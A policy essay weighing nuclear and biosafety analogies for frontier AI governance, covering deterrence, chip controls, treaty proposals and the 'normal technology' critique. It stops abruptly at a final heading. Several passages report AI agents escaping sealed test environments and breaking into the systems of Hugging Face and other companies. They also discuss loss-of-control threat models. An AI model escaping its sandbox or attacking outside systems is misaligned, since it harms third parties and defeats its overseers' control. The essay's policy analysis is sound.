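# Whether nuclear and biosafety analogies mislead about frontier AI risk

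## What the comparisons say and how an analogy can mislead

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models. People who fear that one could cause a catastrophe often compare them to nuclear weapons, nuclear reactors and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, all of which clearly could. Over eight decades, governments have developed treaties, inspections, export controls and laboratory rules to manage these older hazards, and people who accept the comparison can use those policies as models for governing AI. Critics reply that AI differs from uranium and viruses in ways that make such policies a poor fit, though they disagree about whether the differences make AI less dangerous or more.

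In September 2026, Gibbons (2026) called the nuclear comparison "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the media in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. One of her examples is Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe described the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". According to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, he was tacitly defending the Trump administration's hard line on releases, which included using an export control on 12 June to make Anthropic cut off access to its two most powerful models.

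Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has both used the nuclear comparison and declined it. In the January interview behind Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he compared those sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the best analogy at the current stage is to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", and kept "weaponizable nuclear materials" for a stage that might come "relatively soon". The two remarks are compatible because the first is about whether to let a rival have an input and the second is about how a regulator should treat a finished product.

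Frontier AI is also commonly compared to pathogen laboratories. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security researchers then began to speak of an "AI lab leak", according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, likened the warnings about superintelligent chatbots to earlier worries about "gain-of-function" experiments, in which researchers give a pathogen new abilities. The virologist Angela Rasmussen used the comparison to criticize AI companies in her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), which comes with a reminder that virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

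### How a bomb, a laboratory and a model work

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the right material is close together, each split causes more than one further split on average, and the reaction grows explosively within about a millionth of a second. With less material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Very few substances can sustain this reaction. Bomb makers have relied on two, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which are what "fissile material" means here.

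Mined uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without sustaining an explosive reaction. The two are almost identical chemically, so enrichment plants separate them using the tiny difference in their weight. The plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules towards the wall. Each centrifuge has little effect, so plants link hundreds or thousands of them, each passing slightly richer gas to the next. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want around 90 per cent. A plant that has reached reactor grade has already done most of the separating work needed for weapon grade, which is one reason inspectors care so much about civilian plants.

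Reactors make plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant must then dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. Even a group with perfect blueprints cannot build a bomb without fissile material, and both uranium enrichment and plutonium production require large, expensive industrial facilities that are hard to hide.

High-containment laboratories are built to study dangerous organisms without letting them infect staff or escape. Laboratories follow one of four biosafety levels, from BSL-1, for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, to BSL-4, and "high containment" usually means the top two. At BSL-3, used for the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, air flows in from the corridor and staff handle samples inside ventilated cabinets. At BSL-4, used for Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or reach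 into sealed cabinets through fixed gloves, and the building filters the air it expels. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, distinguishes *biosafety*, the management of accidents and errors, from *biosecurity*, the prevention of deliberate misuse. Talk of an AI lab leak borrows from biosafety, while the fear that a terrorist could use a chatbot to make a pathogen is about biosecurity.

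A pathogen also differs from uranium in that it multiplies, so one stolen vial can become any quantity. Several of the worst pathogens live in wild animals or in soil, where guards cannot secure them.

A frontier AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs a passage of text through the function, compares the function's prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the function continues text well. Further training, on people's ratings of its answers or on tasks with checkable solutions, makes it usable as an assistant or as an agent that carries out long jobs. A training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which is why so much of the policy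 debate concerns compute, the hardware and processing that training and use require. Developers learn much of what the model can do by testing it, because nobody writes its abilities in by hand.

Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, that are in effect the model. Copying them is about as easy as copying any other large file. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and runs each request through it, a step engineers call inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although serving millions of users still requires large data centres. Most leading American companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model.

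### Four inferences

An argument by analogy starts from a property that two things share and concludes that they share another. Its strength depends on the link between the two properties. Uranium is a good thing to withhold from a would-be bomb maker because it is indispensable, hard to produce and hard to produce secretly, not because the explosion is large. So even proof that AI might do as much damage as a nuclear weapon would give no reason to think that anyone can withhold it.

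People who compare AI with nuclear or biological hazards usually want one or more of four conclusions:

1. The harm could be as large. A bomb can destroy a city and a pandemic can kill millions. For AI, the conclusion needs a route from software to damage on that scale, and the routes that Amodei wants regulators to test for include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the systems themselves.
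2. A few sites can cause the harm without wide adoption. One reactor at Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and no consumer had to buy anything first. For AI, a model inside a single company, or in the hands of a few users, would have to be able to do great damage whether or not the wider economy had taken it up.
3. Withholding an input can prevent the harm. Here AI needs a chokepoint, an input that the dangerous activity cannot do without and that a few parties can withhold. Advanced chips are the usual candidate. Nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability in few hands, depends on this conclusion.
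4. Precautions can match graded danger. Biosafety levels are the pattern. Several AI developers have adopted something similar in capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. The conclusion holds for AI only if testers can grade a model accurately, and early enough for the grade to matter.

The older hazards do not support all four conclusions equally. Fissile material is the best case for withholding an input. Pathogens are a poor one because they grow and occur in nature, but they make the strongest case for the second conclusion, since one infected laboratory worker could be enough, and they are the source of the graded levels. Someone who groups "nuclear and biological risks" together can end up assuming that AI can be controlled like uranium and can spread like a virus, though no single hazard has both properties.

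Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds that AI resembles nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics". Both carry irreversible, possibly catastrophic outcomes, but fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. In the terms used here, he accepts the first conclusion and doubts the third. Ratcliffe's remark, by contrast, was about the power of the models, and he used it to defend restricting who may have them. A model's power is a reason to restrict it, but whether the restriction would hold depends on how easily others could build an equivalent or steal the weights, which the nuclear comparison cannot settle.

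Comparing AI to nuclear war can imply both that the harm would be enormous and that it would come suddenly. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, agrees that advances in AI demand urgent policy responses. But it calls the equation with a sudden nuclear attack "misleadingly simple" and prefers a comparison with nuclear winter. An enormous harm can still build up slowly enough for institutions to respond, and in that case a defence against a first strike would be the wrong model.

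Some critics reject the comparison entirely. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that any AI policy built around the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. Breadth of use bears on the third conclusion, since withholding something that every industry wants is costly. It matters much less for the first, because a widely useful technology can still permit a catastrophe. The rest of the dispute is easier to follow if the four conclusions are kept separate, and each needs support from evidence about AI.

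### What scholars have used the nuclear case for

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, gives the fullest defence of the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up the reference lists of those she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory and those that made no recommendation for AI.

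She sorted the 43 into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, especially the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive, because he reasoned that even with that level of security, rivals would stay close behind and little time would remain. The second area is international security and strategy. Most writers in this area agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a weapon system, though military uses of AI may produce one. The third is international institutions, for which the favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The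 fourth is domestic safety rules, for which researchers draw lessons from the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries.

Her central finding is that authors use the nuclear comparison for several purposes that do not depend on close similarity, which answers the common complaint that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. One purpose is to supply vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors reworked mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage against critical AI infrastructure deters any state from seeking dominance. Stating the idea in nuclear terms makes it easier to explain how the two situations differ. Another group of researchers combined the nuclear security dilemma with models of patent races and found that spending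 on safety can raise risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

A second purpose is to warn. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. Scholars can also learn about AI by finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for it. Hatz adds a third purpose, which is to open ambitious proposals to discussion, since serious statesmen once considered placing a whole technology under international ownership.

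Hatz's review is a persuasive account of why scholars keep returning to the nuclear case, but it is weaker evidence that they draw the right lessons from it. The selection rules favoured authors who found the comparison useful enough to base recommendations on, and Hatz maps the lessons without testing them. She also repeats a warning from two of the works that there has been only one nuclear history, so nobody can check its lessons against another. The review covers only nuclear technology, so the biosafety analogy would need a separate defence.

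### When a policy is copied

Hatz limits her own defence of analogies. They need only some common ground between the two domains to provide vocabulary, warnings and boldness, but transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. A policy works through a mechanism that relies on facts about the thing it governs.

The comparison with the IAEA shows how an analogy can mislead. Much of the agency's inspection work is bookkeeping. A state declares how much uranium or plutonium it holds, inspectors measure and seal the stock, and a shortfall between the records and the measurements is a sign that someone may have diverted material. This method works because stolen material is missing from the stock. A thief who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted files would find nothing missing. Most of the analyses that Hatz reviewed do stress the limits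 of an "IAEA for AI", and several authors would have inspectors monitor chips instead, which raises the separate question of how closely a chip resembles uranium.

Domestic regulation has the same problem, though it is less visible. Hatz describes the work in this area as "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. One proposal adapts a principle from nuclear regulation and would require developers to show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below fixed limits. For a reactor, engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails and trace what follows. The researchers who recommend such borrowing list AI's "black box" character among the obstacles and propose adaptations to address them. Their plans therefore depend on the fourth conclusion, which concerns whether anyone can reliably grade a model's danger.

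A milder comparison raises the same problems. Amodei's alternative to nuclear-style control is a regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block a release. This is also a policy transfer, and it assumes that an examiner can establish before release how a model will behave afterwards, much as an examiner can with an aircraft. That assumption needs checking as closely as any borrowed from nuclear control.

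## The case for the nuclear comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest account of how nuclear history could guide AI policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They think comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press are useful but leave out the danger to national security. They would rather group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which make a country stronger and can also kill on a huge scale. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Drawing on Cold War deterrence and nonproliferation, they want states to deter one another from racing towards superintelligence and to keep dangerous AI away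 from terrorists. They also want states to compete in safer ways, such as making chips domestically.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The argument for deterrence starts with automated research. Suppose a developer had an AI that could do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if this only made overall progress ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion", a term they reserve for fully autonomous research rather than today's AI-assisted research. Other writers call much the same thing recursive self-improvement.

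The first state to build sufficiently advanced AI might end the nuclear stalemate. Mutual assured destruction works because each side can still retaliate after an attack. AI might remove that ability by revealing where submarines are, tracking mobile missile launchers or making missile defence work. A rival therefore has a strong reason to stop such a project, whether or not it expects the leading state to keep control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it would leave the rival at the leading state's mercy.

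Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that caution alone would restrain the leader in an AI race. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the Manhattan Project, set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above ten per cent if the alternative was to fall behind.

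*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states have the means to intervene in each other's AI projects. Spies can read a company's internal messages. Insiders or hackers can tamper with data or quietly degrade a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that fails, a state can attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. Each superpower can expect the other to wreck an all-out bid for dominance, so neither has much reason to make one. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and says it already exists.

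"Superintelligence Strategy" also borrows from the measures used to maintain Cold War deterrence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because a side that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. The paper argues that states should likewise agree not to fortify data centres. It also proposes that companies build the largest data centres in remote places, as planners did with missile silos. Nuclear strategists mapped the steps by which a crisis could grow, and the paper recommends that AI powers do the same, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes, so that nobody misreads one step as another. Finally, it proposes that rivals admit inspectors, much as states under the Open Skies Treaty let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory. Inspections would help protect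 data centres that only run consumer services from attack.

Deterrence depends on two of the four conclusions that people draw from the nuclear comparison: that AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons, and that a single project could cause that harm without wide adoption. Nobody has to withhold an input, but frontier training has to stay in a few large buildings that a rival can find and damage. The authors acknowledge that development may one day need less centralisation and less compute.

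They also deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a dynamic, as analysts of mutual assured destruction did, and do not want the standoff to last for decades. In their optimistic scenario, the standoff pushes states towards verification, and eventually towards a slow recursion under multilateral supervision.

### Finding the line

The main objection to deterrence by sabotage is that AI progress gives no clear line to enforce. Mutual assured destruction deters one act, a nuclear strike, and satellites would detect a missile launch within minutes. Sabotage has to stop a project somewhere between ordinary commercial training and a bid for dominance, and a rival has to recognise that point from outside. The same cluster can train a customer-service assistant one month and an automated researcher the next. A state could therefore attack an ordinary business by acting too early, or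 wait until its rival already has the advantage. A developer may also cross a rival's line by accident if it does not know where that line is.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer. They name three capabilities that should drive policy: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They don't draw the line at "artificial general intelligence" because AI abilities develop unevenly and will not all reach human level together. Autonomous research matters most between superpowers, since it is the likely route to superintelligence. A rival can also act in stages. It can begin with spying and with sabotage that does little diplomatic damage, and when it is unsure, it can threaten something worse to demand inspections.

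This reduces the problem, but autonomous research will probably also arrive gradually. Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies, and no particular percentage marks the point at which human researchers are no longer involved.

Another weakness of covert sabotage is that its target may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. But deterrence depends on a developer learning what its rival will tolerate, and a developer that blames a ruined run on bad luck learns nothing about that. Hendrycks and colleagues do require each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so the open threat has to convey what a hidden attack cannot. They list "define escalation thresholds and signal intent" among the problems that have no purely technical fix,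 and this one still seems largely unsolved.

### Keeping the means from terrorists

Because terrorists are harder to deter than governments, Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting the capabilities of terrorists and small pariah states. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise. They worry that AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks. They would protect chips, information and finished models with measures taken from weapons control.

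The proposal for chips is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, coordinates controls on nuclear materials, and officials measure shipments before and after transit. Sellers of advanced chips would likewise apply for a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and owners would report resales. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with declared inventories, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and would verify that owners had scrapped obsolete chips. Unlike uranium, a chip could also estimate its own location by measuring signal delays from several landmarks, and switch itself off in the wrong country.

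Advocates of the nuclear comparison argue that chips matter as much as uranium, citing a correlation above 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. They compare this to the way the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. There is good evidence that more compute has produced better models, but it is less relevant to terrorists, who would probably not train a frontier model and could do harm by running one that somebody else had trained. Uranium also has a threshold below which no bomb is possible, whereas a developer with too little compute can still train a weaker model.

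Nuclear and biological weapons set a precedent for keeping dangerous information secret. Governments vet and monitor people who know how to design nuclear weapons, and scientists do not openly share protocols for biological ones. AI developers would similarly protect model weights and research ideas by limiting access and watching for disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but they call security against a superpower "implausible". It could take years, and it would drive away foreign talent at companies where, they say, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals.

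The plan allows for the possibility that China will steal American models, but it rules out publishing their weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. It proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, and cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

Finished models need safeguards too. Some chemical plants automatically inject a neutraliser when they detect someone extracting a hazardous substance without authority, and companies that make DNA to order screen customers so that nobody can buy a dangerous pathogen. AI developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a verified virologist gets more help than an anonymous user. Governments would test these safeguards, as they assess reactors before operation. The authors depart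 from the nuclear model on licensing, which they doubt would suit AI because best practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They also suggest making developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse.

The nonproliferation half of the plan works only if withholding an input can prevent the harm and testers can judge how dangerous a model is well enough to tell when it has the skills of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that the barrier will last. They argue that nonproliferation gives society time to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example by stockpiling protective equipment and hardening infrastructure. How much time it gives depends on how fast others catch up.

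### Denying chips to a rival state

Amodei applies the comparison to a different target, chip exports. His remark about North Korea, made to Bloomberg at Davos in January 2026, concerned the H200, a chip the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell to China. He said "a bit like", and the likeness is loose, since a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to a warhead.

His later essay explains why he thinks the stakes justify such language. He expects AI to reset geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", because a government could put the equivalent of millions of geniuses to work on strategy, drones and weapons research. A country three years behind, he wrote, could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. His argument depends on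 the harm being comparable to that of nuclear weapons and on chips being a real chokepoint. He says existing controls have contributed greatly to the American lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues also support export controls and treat smuggling chips to China as a violation, but they hope China will help guard the chips. Their precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure Russia's loose weapons materials after the Soviet collapse, since neither country would gain if terrorists got them. They also predict that a bid for a decisive lead will provoke sabotage, whereas Amodei wants the democracies to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Both sides can find support in the Cold War, when Western governments restricted exports of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc while working with Moscow to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so the comparison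 does not settle which China policy is right.

### When to apply nuclear rules, and to whom

For domestic policy, Amodei reserves the nuclear comparison for AI that is "a threat to humanity" and needs stricter rules than aircraft do. His example is severe biological risk, where he thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. He does not describe the stricter rules, and says "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". His caution comes partly from experience at Anthropic. He writes that a company with a fixed list of safety requirements could easily spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little. His staged approach depends on precautions being able to match levels of danger, because somebody has to notice when a model needs stricter rules than an aircraft.

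In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues that states should take control of AI now and perhaps own it. He cites the testimony of the people who build AI, the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had also escaped tests and attacked real companies. He argues that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, and that international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear technology, yet governments "ask nothing" of AI companies whose own leaders describe comparable dangers. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits "sounds outlandish".

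Daalder is right that the contrast between how governments treat nuclear technology and AI is striking, but he overstates both sides of it. Amodei said that AI might become like nuclear material, not that it already had. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI companies, which Amodei's essay lists. The state has a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but American companies have run nuclear reactors under licence for decades. A frontier model can be both a commercial product and a potential weapon, so it is hard to know whether it should be regulated like a reactor or like a weapon.

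Daalder's argument holds only if AI could cause as much harm as nuclear weapons and a few companies could cause that harm on their own. His remedy, state custody, also requires that other companies cannot soon build the same thing, since otherwise owning Anthropic would achieve little. Yet he writes that the barriers to building nuclear weapons are "enormous and visible", whereas those around advanced AI "are falling by the month". For Daalder this makes action more urgent, but it also makes state custody less likely to work.

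His history also supports deterrence more than ownership. In his reading, the Baruch Plan failed because it asked the only country with the bomb to give up its advantage in return for a promise. After decades and several near-disasters, nuclear stability eventually came from the fear of mutual destruction.

### A treaty with inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI because militaries want the very capabilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Those now calling for a treaty largely agree about the verification problem and propose arms control as the remedy.

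The most prominent person making the nuclear comparison in autumn 2026 is Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. *Ro Khanna pide a Trump y Xi un acuerdo* (El Diario NY, 2026) reports that on CBS on 20 September he compared winning an AI war to winning a nuclear war. He conceded that Washington could not trust Beijing blindly, and said that an agreement should be modelled on arms-control treaties, with international oversight and checks inside data centres. It would ban recursive self-improvement and require safeguards against using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons. His opinion piece of 1 October, *US and China can't afford an AI arms race* (Khanna, 2026), proposes a plan that includes a global pause on superintelligence and kill switches for all advanced models.

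According to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), Khanna also wrote to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, to ask whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency if the United States and China signed a treaty. He admitted that they were unlikely to answer in full and that a treaty was unlikely soon. He proposed a working group of American and Chinese experts in the meantime.

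Others name particular nuclear agreements as models. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared decommissioning a data centre to decommissioning missiles under the START treaties between Washington and Moscow.

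MIRI has gone furthest in drafting terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and some AI research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations and prohibit runs above 10²⁴, as well as further training of an existing model above 10²³. The rules would cover any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the prohibited level in about two years. An executive council, at first just the two governments, would approve inspections of suspicious sites by unanimous vote,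 so either government could block one.

A limit on compute partly addresses the complaint that AI progress offers no clear line, because inspectors can count chips and estimate operations. But it would ban large training runs whether or not they were dangerous, and regulators would need to tighten it regularly as developers learned to do more with less compute. Khanna's ban on recursive self-improvement targets the danger more directly, but the line is again unclear because it is hard to say when research has become autonomous. Khanna described the forbidden technology to NBC as AI "that isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and said that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

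Both versions depend on the conclusion that a single laboratory could cause harm on a nuclear scale. MIRI's version also depends heavily on chips being scarce enough to count and control, while Khanna's depends more on inspectors being able to judge what a laboratory is doing.

The most common objection is that China would not comply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. NIPP (2026), an American defence institute, published the argument that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, citing Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties as a precedent. Khanna replies that Beijing has its own reason to take part, since a closed society has even more to fear from AI that escapes human control. That may be so, but this fear gives China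 a reason to restrain its own laboratories, not to admit foreign inspectors.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical best practices and avoid an arms-control-style deal. Suspicion of cheating does not by itself rule out a treaty, because negotiators of nuclear agreements assumed that the other side might cheat and designed inspections accordingly. But inspectors under START could count missiles and warheads. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one, so inspectors of AI would need to see what the machines are doing as well as the machines themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day examine code on site and report only whether a developer had complied, an idea they call "speculative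 but increasingly plausible".

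## The normal-technology case against the comparison

Treaties on training runs and controls on chips depend on governments being able to limit a dangerous capability to a few actors for long enough to matter. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, doubt that governments can. The best-known statement of that doubt is their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* as one of the wisest things he had read on AI. He accepted that it fits much of the evidence so far, but asked, "But what if it's wrong?" Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight Institute.

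In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal kinds. Their use of "normal" includes electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. They argue that AI affects society through products, working habits and institutions, each of which takes time to change. By August 2024, for instance, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI such as chatbots, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

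Narayanan and Kapoor reject the nuclear weapons comparison for accidents with AI products and say that nuclear power is the right parallel. They argue that states raced to build bombs but not reactors because an unsafe reactor mostly hurts the country that runs it, and that a public backlash then held the industry back in many countries. Chernobyl fits the claim about local harm poorly, since its fallout crossed borders. They leave out military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. This is a large exclusion, because nuclear weapons are the most natural comparison for military uses. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster progress, object in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that armed forces now depend on civilian models, and that nobody can dismiss an arms race while setting the military aside.

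### Why they expect nonproliferation to fail

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against nonproliferation as a defence against misuse by terrorists, criminals and hostile states. They use the term for export controls, licences for building or distributing models, and bans on open-weight release. They start from the fact that the techniques are no secret, since many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. A rich company or state can also easily afford a training run, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price. Public knowledge alone would not distinguish AI from nuclear weapons, since the principles of a fission weapon have been public for decades and only nine states have one. The argument therefore depends on a further claim, which Kapoor and Narayanan make in their reply to Thompson, that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.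 If advanced chips are such a bottleneck, it matters much less that the techniques are widely known.

They then say that rivals, especially states, can match the frontier within months, and that the public is at most a few months behind it. The actual gap may vary by capability, but their view of chip controls depends on it being short. They regard those controls as a modest measure of the kind countries routinely use to protect a technical lead, and as far less effective at keeping a dangerous capability from becoming widely available, since a terrorist who can download a model doesn't need to train one.

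If a government still tried to stop AI capabilities from spreading, it would have to restrict open-weight models, and then paid access to the strongest closed ones. That would require a licensing system with continuing authority over releases, and Kapoor and Narayanan think control over what researchers may publish could soon follow. They ask supporters of such measures where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers may travel. They add that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so each new one could add to the state's powers. Governments did tighten nuclear inspections after Iraq hid a weapons programme, but they kept regulating the same two materials.

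This prediction of escalating powers applies to a government that wants to deny a capability to others permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want nonproliferation to buy time for resilience, have partly answered the challenge by drawing their line for open release at an expert virologist's skills. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner rejects the word "nonproliferation" but would still make the most of the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Anyone with that limited aim already expects the controls to erode. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to agreeing, writing that government testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

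Their last objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single point of control. A leaked file of weights, a failed safeguard or a cheaper way of training could defeat the whole policy at once, and a society that relied on it would be unprepared. They compare this to a dam breaking. Limiting the number of models also makes each model's flaws more dangerous, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. And if only a few companies can build frontier models, only their staff have the deep access that some safety research needs.

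The dam is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation alone. It counts against combining nonproliferation with resilience only if controls on companies draw money and attention away from resilience. The 2025 essay makes that claim, but the 2026 reply gives a different reason why the United States has neglected resilience. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and fund them, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals, utilities and local governments to act on what they learn, and decades of accumulated procedure have made all of this harder. A president acting alone can impose controls on AI companies, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. On this account, the neglect of resilience came first and is the reason controls appeal to people.

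### What makes an intervention extraordinary

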